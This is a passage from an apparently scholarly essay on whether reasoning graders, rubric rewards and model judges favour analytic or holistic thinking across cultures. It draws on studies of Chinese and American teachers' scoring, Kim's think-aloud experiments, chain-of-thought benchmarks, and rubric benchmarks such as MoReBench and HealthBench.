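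Students in the two countries differ in the same direction as their teachers. In earlier research that Cai summarises, more than 20% of American sixth-graders tried to draw the 20-step staircase, and nearly 10% of American eighth-graders tried to draw one with 100 steps. Only a few Chinese students drew the smaller staircase and none tried the larger. Algebra lessons don't seem to explain the difference. Chinese sixth-graders had already had about 20 of them, but American eighth-graders who had studied algebra were still more likely to use concrete representations than Chinese fourth-graders. Cai suggests that students pick up their teachers' preferences.

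A defender of the East–West theory can fairly reply, at least about the pictures, that notation is different from cognitive style. Counting 210 drawn blocks is not holistic. Levelling the hats is more holistic, since it compares each week with the whole month, but the teachers' scores don't distinguish between the two kinds of drawing. These studies therefore measure a preference about representation, and the gap of 0.69 can't be read as a gap in cognitive style.

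The reply doesn't explain the Chinese teachers' reasons as well. They complained that the method "doesn't generalise", and Nisbett and colleagues associate a preference for rules that cover every case with analytic thinking. The defender could add that Chinese scholars historically did better at algebra than geometry, or that a teacher who marks with future exams in mind is paying attention to context. But if the theory can explain a Chinese preference for algebra as easily as a Chinese preference for pictures, neither preference is evidence for it.

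### Essays

Essays leave more room than mathematics for cultural differences in how people organise an argument. Robert Kaplan's 1966 article on "cultural thought patterns" started contrastive rhetoric, which compares how writers from different languages structure their texts. Kaplan described English paragraphs as running in a straight line and those of East Asian writers as circling their subject. Critics objected that he treated English as the norm, lumped very different languages together and inferred ways of thinking from students still learning to write in English. Later researchers put more weight on schooling, the type of text and how well people write in their first language.

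Even if writers from different cultures organise essays differently, graders might not score them differently. According to *Cross-Cultural Differences in Written Discourse Patterns*, few researchers have examined how native English readers judge Japanese patterns of organisation in English. In *The Relative Influence of Language Use Errors and Coherence Breaks*, Kobayashi describes an experiment in which 465 readers in Japan scored English essays that followed either an American or a Japanese pattern but otherwise had the same content. The readers were Japanese students, Japanese teachers of English and native English-speaking teachers.

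The pattern made no significant difference to the scores, but errors in grammar and vocabulary did. On a ten-point scale, they lowered the average score for clarity from 8.06 to 6.89 and for content from 7.13 to 6.43, although the ideas hadn't changed. Japanese and native English-speaking teachers both marked the content down for these errors.

This counts against a strong version of Kaplan's idea, but not decisively. If Japanese readers preferred the Japanese pattern and native English speakers the American one, the two preferences could cancel out in the overall average. Nearly all the native English-speaking teachers also worked in Japan and may have been used to Japanese students' essays.

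Experience matters here too, though in the other direction. Shi, Wang and Wen, in *Teaching Experience and Evaluation of Second-Language Students' Writing*, had 46 English teachers in mainland China score ten essays, and the most experienced gave lower marks than their colleagues on four of them. Researchers who compared experienced teachers in one country with new ones in another could easily mistake this for a cultural difference.

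### When the marking guide is specific

Cai's teachers had only a short, general scale. The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which tests fourth- and eighth-graders around the world, gives its markers a separate guide for each question that requires a written answer (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024, *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS*). Each guide sets out what earns credit, often with examples of the least complete answer that still qualifies. National representatives practise on sample answers, settle their disagreements and then train markers in their own countries. The training includes an instruction not to penalise errors in grammar, punctuation or spelling.

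With this preparation, markers from different countries usually agree. TIMSS reports that they gave the same score 94% of the time on average for eighth-grade mathematics in 2011, although agreement fell just below 80% on some questions. Older guides also used a two-digit code. The first digit gave the marks and the second could record the student's method, so a drawing and an equation could earn the same marks but receive different codes.

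The cross-country check uses only answers written in English, so it can't show whether a marker in Japan and a marker in Brazil treat their own students' explanations alike. Many of the answers are probably short, which leaves less room for style than a page of reasoning would. Representatives from many countries help draft the guides, but the pilot test that refines them takes place in English-speaking countries, and the training materials are based on its answers. High agreement shows that people from many countries can learn to apply one standard, but they might have chosen a different standard themselves.

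Wang and Cai suggest testing whether detailed scoring guides would make teachers' scores more consistent. Giving such a guide to the same American and Chinese teachers would show how much the gap between their scores shrinks when the criteria leave less to their judgement.

### Labels from one country's annotators

Labelling reasoning steps for PRMs falls somewhere between these two situations. PRM800K's labellers, whose countries are unknown, had detailed instructions, like TIMSS markers. But they also had to decide whether a step was "insightful" or "appropriate", which leaves about as much to personal judgement as Cai's scale did. The annotators' own schooling is likely to matter more when the criteria are loose, and the conventions of whoever wrote the criteria are likely to matter more when they are tight.

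On a scale from 0 to 1, the Chinese elementary teachers' preference for symbolic solutions is 0.69/4, or about 0.17, and the Americans' is about 0.01. As a rough estimate, a grader that learned equally from both groups would score symbolic solutions about 0.09 higher than other solutions. Mixing nationalities would therefore weaken one group's preference but not remove it, unless the other group had an equal and opposite preference.

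Step labels may vary less across cultures than these teachers' scores, because labellers mostly judge whether a step is correct, and every step of the hats drawing is correct. Teachers also take off marks to teach children good habits, which nobody needs to do for a language model. But people can disagree even about correctness. A labeller who reads "1 + 2 = 3 + 3 = 6" as a record of someone adding up would accept it, while one who insists that both sides of an equals sign must match would mark an error at the first equals sign. The American teachers gave that solution an average score of 3.62, and the Chinese elementary teachers gave it 2.39.

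A developer who hired these Chinese teachers to correct a grader's supposed Western bias toward rules and formal notation would probably have strengthened that bias.

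## Does putting reasoning into words favour some thinkers or some problems?

If people from some cultures find it harder to reason in words, a grader that scores written reasoning will put them at a disadvantage, whichever style of reasoning it prefers. The psychologist Heejung Kim ran six experiments, published in 2002 and 2008, to test whether they do find it harder.

### Thinking aloud over a puzzle

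Kim (2002), in *We Talk, Therefore We Think?*, begins by contrasting Western writers since Plato, who have often treated thought as inner speech, with Buddhist and Taoist practice, which connects silence with insight. In the first experiment, 34 East Asian American and 41 European American students at Stanford, all native English speakers, solved 20 of the harder items from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Each item is a three-by-three grid of abstract figures with one missing, and the solver must work out the grid's rules to pick the missing figure from eight options. About half of each group thought aloud, alone in a room with a tape recorder, and the rest got no instructions about talking.

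East Asian Americans solved 9.2 items on average when they thought aloud and 12.4 when they didn't, a difference of about d = 0.9. European Americans solved 9.8 when they thought aloud and 9.4 when they didn't. Thinking aloud had no reliable effect on how long either group took, and East Asian Americans didn't report more nervousness when they did it.

In the second experiment, 22 East Asian Americans and 23 European Americans in Los Angeles solved ten items in silence and then ten aloud. Talking lowered the East Asian Americans' scores and raised the European Americans' scores. The students had also rated statements such as "talking clarifies thinking", and European Americans agreed with them somewhat more. Students who agreed more tended to benefit more from talking (r = 0.39). But the belief scale was poor, with a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.24, when consistent answers would put it close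 to 1. The correlation also pools the two groups, which differed both in their beliefs and in how talking affected them, so it could arise even if beliefs had no effect.

The third experiment examined the mechanism with 44 East Asian Americans and 42 European Americans. After everyone solved ten items in silence, half of each group thought aloud while solving more, and the other half repeatedly recited the alphabet. Reciting occupies the speech system, so it should hinder people who solve the puzzles by talking to themselves more than people who think in images. Thinking aloud should be harder for those who think in images, because they have to translate their thoughts into words.

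European Americans solved 1.3 fewer items when reciting and no fewer when thinking aloud. East Asian Americans solved 1.5 fewer when thinking aloud and 0.4 fewer when reciting, though the 0.4 drop isn't reliable. The overall pattern is statistically clear, but when Kim directly compared how much reciting hurt each group, the difference fell short of significance. The evidence that talking affects the groups differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that inner speech is the reason.

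### Only when the problem is hard

If translating thoughts into words takes effort, it should do the most harm on puzzles that are already demanding. Kim (2008), in *Culture and the Cognitive and Neuroendocrine Responses to Speech*, tested this first with 18 European Americans and 18 students visiting from Taiwan and Japan. They played Set, a game of finding three symbols that are either all alike or all different on each of four features. Talking lowered the visitors' scores on this game but not on an easy version, where they only had to find three symbols of the same colour. The visitors spoke their native languages, so poor English can't explain the result.

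Nearly everyone got full marks on the easy version, which could have hidden a harmful effect of talking, so the next experiment measured time. Its 32 European American and 35 East Asian American participants had to solve each item before moving on. On hard matrices, talking added 2.3 minutes for East Asian Americans and 0.8 for European Americans. On easy matrices meant for young children, it added about 0.4 minutes for both groups.

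The last experiment gave a weaker result. East Asian Americans again did worse when talking, but not reliably, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed significance. Kim suggests that this sample was more Americanised because it included people whose families had been in the United States longer. The drop appeared among the children of immigrants and not among later generations, but that comparison included only about 20 people.

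The table shows the average number of items solved in the five experiments that counted them, using only the hard puzzles.

| Experiment | East Asian group, silent | East Asian group, aloud | European Americans, silent | European Americans, aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002, first (of 20) | 12.4 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| 2002, second (of 10) | 5.3 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 2002, third (of 10) | 6.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
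| 2008, first (of 5) | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 2008, third (of 10) | 6.3 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

In every row, the East Asian group did better than the other group when working silently, and talking removed most or all of that lead. An examiner who heard only the spoken attempts would have thought the groups about equally able.

The results are consistent, but one researcher ran all six experiments, with small groups and mostly one kind of puzzle. No independent laboratory appears to have published a direct replication. Kim expects the effect to be narrow. People do mental arithmetic largely in words, so talking should do little harm whatever their background. Puzzles that need a flash of insight are hard to put into words, so talking should impair everyone's performance. Matrices show a cultural difference because people can solve them with or without words. Most PRMs grade mathematics, which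 may be more like mental arithmetic than matrices.

A study that did not compare cultures also found that talking can hurt problem solving. In *Silence Is Golden*, Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2018) had 156 people solve 20 verbal puzzles alone and quietly, alone and aloud, or in talking pairs. The pooled answers of people who work separately are often better than those of pairs, but when the people working separately had thought aloud, their pooled answers were no better. Sio and colleagues conclude that putting ideas into words is a key reason groups underperform.

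All these participants only had to say what they were thinking. Explaining *why* is more likely to change people's thinking, because they may start looking for the option they can best justify rather than the best one. A grader that requires a justification for every step requires this kind of explanation.

### Where written reasoning helps models

Early evidence on language models also suggested that the benefit of words depends on the problem. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Each compared telling a model to reason step by step with telling it to answer directly. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with written steps and 56.1 without. In their own tests of 14 models, up to 95% of the gain on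 MMLU, a broad exam, came from items with an equals sign in the question or the answer.

Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Most of the gain came from working through the plan and keeping track of intermediate results, and little came from having a plan. A conventional program carried out the plans even better.

Liu and colleagues looked for tasks on which written reasoning harms models' performance, starting with tasks that people do worse when they deliberate. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes one such task, which is to see strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar and then judge whether new strings fit it. People do this well by intuition and worse when they put their reasoning into words, and the models' accuracy also fell when they reasoned in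 writing. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* lists describing faces and learning rules with exceptions as other tasks where Liu and colleagues found harm.

Most of these results come from models that were prompted to reason. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, but the problem remains. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could infer the rules of altered games from examples. Most models scored over 90% on ordinary rules. On one hidden chess rule, models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o, scored 55–65%, while reasoning models scored below 25%.

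The models in that comparison may also differ in other ways. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared each model with itself, using more and less thinking. It tested how models understand sentences like "Some boys play". Logically, this is true even if all the boys play, but listeners usually infer that not all of them do. More thinking made 30 of 40 open models more literal about "some", "or" or both. The share of "not all" readings of "some" fell by 28 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and by 21 for GPT-5.

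Choosing a word's formal definition over its normal use looks like the preference for rules over intuition that Norenzayan and colleagues reported in European Americans. But the same thinking made Qwen3-8B 17.5 points more accurate at understanding indirect answers to questions and 10.7 points more accurate on figurative language. Both tasks depend on context, so a general shift from context to rules would have lowered these scores. The developer's country doesn't explain the direction of the effect either, because thinking made DeepSeek-V4, another Chinese model, less literal about "some".

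The effect also depends on how long the model thinks. When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 128 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), its conversational readings of "some" rose by 37 points. After 1,024 tokens, they were 22 points below the level without thinking. The model tended to accept the conversational reading early in its reasoning and reject it later.

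Results from other recent tests don't divide neatly between analytic and holistic problems either. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.90 without thinking and 0.82 with it on character-level tasks such as recognising palindromes, which depend entirely on rules. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with social intent and hurt on some questions about physics. Findings on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, are mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links long deliberation to failure and reports the best results for moderate reasoning, while *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favourable to reasoning.

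Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. Reasoning greatly reduced stereotyped word pairings in the OpenAI and Anthropic models but hardly changed them in Google's and Meta's. It did not similarly reduce associations unrelated to social groups.

Longer written reasoning isn't always better, even in mathematics. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports the fewest errors at intermediate trace lengths. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews research reporting that the best length shrinks as models become more capable.

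### Other formats and Chinese questions

Written reasoning can take forms other than full sentences. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five formats on 15 open models. Ordinary step-by-step prose did best on school arithmetic. On logic questions, the best format was a compact sketch, such as a line of set notation for an argument about penguins, birds and wings. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 51.8% of the logic questions correctly with the sketch and 40.0% with prose. Formats that explore several solution paths helped mainly on hard, open-ended puzzles, and only in large models.

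The commonsense results are hard to interpret because, for medium-sized models, the paper reports accuracy barely above 6% in one place but 73–81% for the 7-billion-parameter model in another. Guessing on these five-option questions would give 20%, so the low figure probably reflects answers in the wrong format.

Guo and colleagues also trained the Qwen model to choose a format for each question. They rewarded correct answers, slightly penalised length and gave a bonus for inventing a format that worked. The model averaged 58.8% across the five tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best single format. A reward based mostly on answers can therefore encourage variety. But all five formats are ways of searching or calculating, and they differ more in explicitness and notation than in cognitive style.

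*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents 646 questions in Chinese that each require a chain of three or six facts. One asks when a Russian scientist died, identifying him only as a winner of the physics Nobel Prize in the year Vladimir Putin first became president. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on whole questions rose from 39% to 48%, but its accuracy on the separate links of the three-fact questions rose only from 63% to 65%. Thinking mainly helped the model put the facts together, so the improvement is not clear evidence that written reasoning suits another culture.

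Telling models to reason step by step had a smaller effect. It added about 1.3 points for two Chinese models and 2.6 for two American ones, averaged over the prompts that You and colleagues tried. With English instructions and no worked example, it lowered the Chinese models' score from 64.5% to 61.0%.

These results show that written reasoning works in Chinese and on Chinese subject matter, one of the benchmark's six domains, but not that it suits a Chinese way of reasoning. The researchers built every question as a chain of separate facts and rejected links such as "Which Japanese city is best?" that have no definite answer. Chained questions like these have to be broken into steps in any language.

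### Silent thought and a model's notebook

Kim's experiments and the model tests compare different things. Kim's silent students could think for as long as they liked, but a model with thinking switched off can't, because it does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. For a long calculation, a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) likens to a person doing mathematics in a notebook. Switching thinking off is therefore more like making a student answer at once than letting the student work in silence.

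Models can solve some problems without writing out their reasoning. In the same paper, ChatGPT models solved most of a set of trick questions even when told to give the shortest possible answer. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) found that misleading similarities between words made both people and models worse at a set of analogies, and pushed people to reason one step at a time. Their study leaves open whether step-by-step thinking helps people and models for the same reason. An experiment closer to Kim's would give a model the same amount of computation with and without readable words.

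So a cost of talking in people isn't evidence of a cost of writing in models. What does carry over is the position of the grader, which can't give credit for reasoning that isn't on the page. On tasks where words do harm, this can make training reward the worse method. Suppose a model judges letter strings correctly 80% of the time when it just answers and 70% of the time when it first writes out a rule. A grader gives a weight w to the written reasoning and the rest to the answer. It gives the written rules 0.6 on average and a bare answer 0 for reasoning:

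average score of a bare answer = (1 − w) × 0.8

average score with a written rule = (1 − w) × 0.7 + w × 0.6

The written rule scores higher whenever w is above 1/7, or about 14%. At equal weights, it scores 0.65 and the bare answer scores 0.40, so training would push the model towards the less accurate method. With an outcome reward, w is zero and the bare answer scores higher.

Such a bias towards explicitness is different from a preference for analytic answers, but it could still favour one culture's thinkers if people write the examples that models learn from and some of those people reason less well in words. However, Kim's students had to talk *while* solving problems, whereas someone writing an example can solve the problem silently first and explain it afterwards. Annotators who have to explain each judgement as they make it would be more like Kim's students.

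## What do rubrics and model judges reward outside mathematics?

The psychology experiments suggest that cultures differ least on formal problems and most on open questions, such as why a student's marks have fallen. No program can check the answer to a question like that, so developers often base the reward on a rubric. Whoever writes the rubric decides which features of an answer and its reasoning to reward.

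### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, and each criterion had to be gradable on its own. The same models labelled every criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

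During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question. In one version of the method, a model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is a weight, and each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that rewards are comparable between questions with long and short rubrics.

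One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The two essential criteria are the right formula and the right dose. The three important criteria are using the patient's data, explaining why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first, and showing the multiplication step by step. With one optional criterion and one pitfall, the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that gives only the right dose scores 1.0/5.3, or about 0.19. One that meets every criterion except showing the multiplication scores 0.87.

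In the previous section's example, training favoured a less accurate method once written reasoning carried more than 14% of the weight. In this rubric, everything other than the dose carries 81%. This weighting may be sensible, since a doctor should be able to see where a dose comes from, but it heavily rewards explicitness.

In a second version, the judge reads all the criteria and gives the whole answer one rating from 1 to 10, so the judge determines how the criteria combine. This version did better overall than adding up separate verdicts.

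### How reliable are the judges?

*MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, gives its judge very short instructions. The judge gets a response and a criterion and must answer only yes or no. *MetaRubric* (2026) is stricter, requiring the judge to give a verdict on every criterion, cite specific evidence, and look for "substantive correctness, not tone, headings, or topical overlap". If the judge follows these instructions, answers that merely look organised should have less of an advantage.

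Model judges still make many mistakes. In *MoReBench*, the chosen judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 76 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy that weights met and unmet criteria equally. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that judges can be more likely to reject a met criterion than to accept an unmet one. Three model judges agreed with human experts 89–98% of the time when the experts said a criterion was not met, but only 22–49% of the time when the experts said it was met.

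A strict judge could disadvantage holistic answers if they leave more for the reader to infer. The second colleague, for example, never says outright that the lost friend is a cause of the falling marks. A human reader will infer it, but a judge that checks for an explicit statement might miss it. This is a guess, because none of these papers breaks down the judge's errors by reasoning style.

Language is another source of error. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that model judges are inconsistent across languages, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only about 0.3, and that a criterion such as "respectful" means something different in English than in Japanese or Korean, which have elaborate systems of polite speech.

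### Who wrote the criteria, and what do they cover?

HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of medical advice, contains 5,000 conversations. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the developers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and Gunjal and colleagues count about 48,000 criteria. Each criterion falls under accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. None of these categories is for reasoning, though an individual criterion may require an explanation. The test mainly assesses what the advice contains.

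*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of the physicians' verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, the choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest was specific to the case. The 2.4% covers only general strictness, so a grader's background could still matter. A physician who favoured connected explanations over ranked lists could have the same average as a colleague with the opposite preference. The analysis also doesn't compare countries.

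Physicians' criteria also had no clear advantage as a reward. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on physicians' rubrics and another on rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers. On held-out HealthBench questions, the first model scored 34.8% and the second 35.9%. When o3-mini wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. For this purpose, the reference answer's content seems to matter more than whether a person or a model turns it into criteria.

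*MoReBench* is much more directly about reasoning. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. Other experts then reviewed each rubric. Twenty-nine of the 53 writers were from the United States, nine from the United Kingdom and six from Canada, together 83%. One was from Korea, and none was from China or Japan.

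*MoReBench* applies its criteria to both a model's reasoning trace and its final response. About 76% of the criteria concern reasoning. Of all the criteria, 39% cover identifying the relevant considerations, 24% cover how an answer weighs and integrates them, and 13% cover whether the reasoning is clear and systematic. The remaining 24% concern helpful and harmless outcomes.

| Rubrics | Who wrote the criteria | Where they were from | Share about reasoning |
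|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards | OpenAI models, from reference answers | Not applicable | Not reported |
| HealthBench | Physicians | 60 countries | No separate category |
| *MoReBench* | 53 experts in moral philosophy | Ten countries, 83% from the US, UK and Canada | About 76% |

*MoReBench* checked whether its rubrics favour a particular conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote high-quality arguments for one choice, and other experts wrote equally good arguments for the opposite choice. The average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ reliably. But this doesn't test for a preference in reasoning style, because both groups had the same instructions for writing a high-quality argument. They had to reason like "a trained philosopher", weigh competing values, and separate claims about what is from claims about what ought to be. The instructions for a low-quality argument included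 making "no obvious distinction" between these two kinds of claim. A holistic argument that deliberately mixes them, for example by treating a son's duties as part of what being a son means, would fit the low-quality description better.

The writers' nationality didn't give American models an advantage. Alibaba's two Qwen3 models met more of the criteria for identifying considerations, clarity and integration than any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Length is the likely reason, since a longer trace has more chances to meet a criterion. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a version of the score that penalises long traces.

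### Scoring the two answers about the student

The two colleagues from the opening section give the same facts and advice about the student whose marks have fallen. The first separates and ranks the causes, while the second describes how they fit together. The rubric below has six criteria and uses the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The verdicts are ones a reasonable judge might give.

| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
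|---|---|---|---|
| Connects her short sleep with the morning tests | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends a practical first step | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions the loss of her closest friend | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses evidence to rule out loss of interest | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Identifies distinct causes and assesses the weight of each | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids blaming her character | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The weights add up to 5.0, so the rewards are

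first answer = 5.0 / 5.0 = 1.00

second answer = (5.0 − 0.7) / 5.0 = 0.86

Now add a seventh criterion, "explains how the circumstances reinforce one another", and call it essential. The total weight rises to 6.0. The second answer meets the new criterion and the first doesn't:

first answer = 5.0 / 6.0 = 0.83

second answer = (4.3 + 1.0) / 6.0 = 0.88

The second answer now scores higher. If the new criterion were important rather than essential, the two answers would tie at 5.0/5.7, or 0.88. Each of the two rubrics would train a model to write more like the colleague whose answer it scores higher, although five of the criteria have nothing to do with how the answers differ.

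The verdicts are also open to dispute. The first colleague links two circumstances by saying that dropping out of the study group may explain the late homework. A lenient judge could accept that as meeting the seventh criterion, and the first answer would then score 1.00 again.

Even how a reviewer divides a criterion can change which answer wins. Reviewers for *MoReBench* had to split any criterion that tests two things, such as "identifies distinct causes and assesses the weight of each". Suppose a reviewer splits it into two criteria worth 0.7 each and the second answer fails both. With the essential criterion about links still in place, the first answer would earn 5.7/6.7, or 0.85, and the second 5.3/6.7, or 0.79. The reviewer could also split the criterion about links into one for the friend and the chemistry and another for the late homework and falling behind, which would favour the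 second answer. Splitting gives more weight to whatever the reviewer splits most finely, so it doesn't inherently help one style.

### Is a checklist analytic by construction?

A critic could object that a checklist is analytic whatever its items say, so arguing over individual criteria misses the point. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* defines a rubric partly by the requirement that its criteria form "mutually independent units". Adding up the marks then gives each unit a fixed value. In the six-item rubric, mentioning the lost friend is always worth 0.7/5.0, or 0.14, whether or not the answer also mentions that chemistry got harder. The second colleague thinks the lost friend matters *because* chemistry got harder, so scoring each fact separately already favors the first colleague's view.

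The obvious reply is that a criterion can name a relation, as the seventh one does. Mathematically, this reply is complete. Let c₁ be 1 if an answer mentions the friend and c₂ be 1 if it mentions the chemistry. A rubric can include a further term that counts only when both are present:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₁₂c₁c₂

A weighted sum can reproduce any way of scoring combinations of yes-or-no features if it has enough terms like the last one, some of them possibly negative. In practice, nobody will write a criterion for every combination, since six circumstances have 15 possible pairs and 63 possible combinations in all. The rubric's author must foresee which links matter, and an answer gets no credit for a link the author didn't foresee. The same is true of an unforeseen single cause, but there are far more possible links than causes.

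*MoReBench* supports the reply only in part. Its definition of the "logical process" criteria includes justifying how considerations interact. In a sample rubric, a climbing team must decide whether to continue towards a summit for the sake of medical research when its strongest climber shows signs of altitude sickness. Some of the "logical process" criteria require connecting considerations, such as recognising that continuing with a sick colleague may also threaten the research. Others require only a single consequence, such as the loss of grant funding if the team turns back. A list of separate consequences could therefore earn many of the marks meant for explaining how considerations interact.

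The sample rubric also includes something close to a criterion for compromise. It takes off marks for claiming that one option is "universally" correct, and the general instructions allow some answers to end by explaining the trade-offs between several valid options. Someone who looks for truth on both sides can do well on such a rubric. But the climbing rubric also requires a clear conclusion about whether to push on or turn back.

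Some newer reward designs let certain criteria override others instead of simply adding up the marks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward drops to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. This prevents a model from offsetting a serious failure with minor extras. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, lets a confirmed pitfall cancel the credit for everything else. In both designs, the value of one criterion depends on another, but only through a fixed rule of priority, which is hardly holistic. Whether a rubric adds up marks is therefore a poor guide to which cognitive style it favours.

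The critic also confuses marking an answer in parts with wanting it written in parts. The second colleague wrote a connected account and still scored 0.86 on a rubric with no criterion for how the causes affect one another. A teacher can check a story for its setting, plot and ending without wanting the pupil to write three lists. Training could still push models towards lists if judges find items more easily in a list than in connected prose. One could test this by writing the same points both ways and counting how many criteria the judge marks as met in each version.

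A checklist doesn't have to favour analytic reasoning, but it tends not to reward connections between causes unless someone writes criteria for them. None of these projects reports what share of its criteria do this, so we don't know how common it is. When a model writes a rubric from a reference answer, the criteria will probably list the causes separately if the reference answer does.

### "Analytic" and "holistic" marking

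Teachers also use "holistic" and "analytic" to describe ways of marking. Holistic marking gives one overall grade based on all the criteria, while analytic marking grades each criterion separately. Neither term describes the student's reasoning. A teacher could mark a geometric proof holistically, or mark a family history analytically, with a separate grade for how well it connects events.

It might seem that model judges would agree with people more often when they mark one criterion at a time. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested this on student essays and on answers to instructions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how people and the model rank pairs of essays:

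τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

That version of τ assumes no ties, while the paper's version adjusts for them. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 would mean that the two rankings put 75% of pairs in the same order.

On one set of argumentative essays, GPT-4o's overall grades correlated with people's at τ = 0.44. When it marked five features separately, such as ideas and organisation, the correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.50, and adding context and examples raised them to between 0.47 and 0.55. By contrast, Llama 3.1's overall grades correlated more strongly with people's (0.58) than its marks for separate features did (0.49 to 0.56). The comparison is rough because the overall and separate human marks came from two datasets whose criteria only partly overlap. Still, marking features separately isn't consistently more reliable, so reliability alone doesn't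 justify breaking every judgement into parts.

### Criteria adapted to one country

Developers outside the United States have adopted the same format. The Brazilian test *Prosa* (2026) grades chat answers on yes-or-no criteria, partly because a single overall grade is hard to reproduce. For *Beyond Fluency* (2026), Saudi experts wrote 31 prompts that require knowledge of local life, and answers are scored on separate pass-or-fail criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent medical rubric tests in Chinese and one for Kampo, Japan's traditional medicine. The Kampo test is especially relevant because Kampo descends from traditional Chinese medicine, which Nisbett and colleagues use as an example of treating the body as a whole. Physicians evidently found a checklist usable even there, although it may not capture everything a Kampo practitioner would value.

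As with PRMs, wide adoption is only weak evidence of cultural neutrality, since these developers mostly change the tests' content. *Prosa*, for example, takes its scoring formula from an earlier English-language test.

*Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025), an early study of HealthBench in Japan, suggested that much of the content needed changing. A language model judged 82% of the conversations directly usable in Japanese medicine, but only 39% of the criteria. The counts behind the second figure add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, so it probably refers to whole rubrics. The researchers also graded GPT-4.1's Japanese answers against the English criteria. The model scored 0.446, compared with 0.479 in English. Accuracy fell by 0.07 and instruction following by 0.24, which the researchers attribute partly to a judge that reads the English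 wording too literally.

For *JHealthBench-L*, Japanese physicians revised the rubrics for 79 consultations, starting from drafts by a language model. They replaced foreign emergency numbers with Japanese ones, and American blood-pressure categories with those in the Japanese guidelines. The team graded 18 models with both the revised rubrics and a plain translation. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the same answers were graded twice. The ranking of the models stayed much the same (τ = 0.82).

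The changes affect scores, but nearly all the published examples concern drugs, institutions and guidelines. The physicians could rewrite any criterion but wrote only 4.4% of them from scratch. They may have been content with the reasoning that HealthBench rewards, or they may only have been doing what the project required, which was to adapt an existing test.

### A test of cultural knowledge

Reward models can also get culture wrong more directly, by preferring an answer that describes the wrong customs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with the Cultural Awareness Reward Modeling Benchmark (CARB), which has 8,576 questions about ten cultures, each with its own language, including Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese and Thai. The questions cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and language,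 such as the meaning of idioms. For each question, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Language models wrote the wrong answers using reference material that didn't match the question's culture. The best grader, a Qwen3 model, was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

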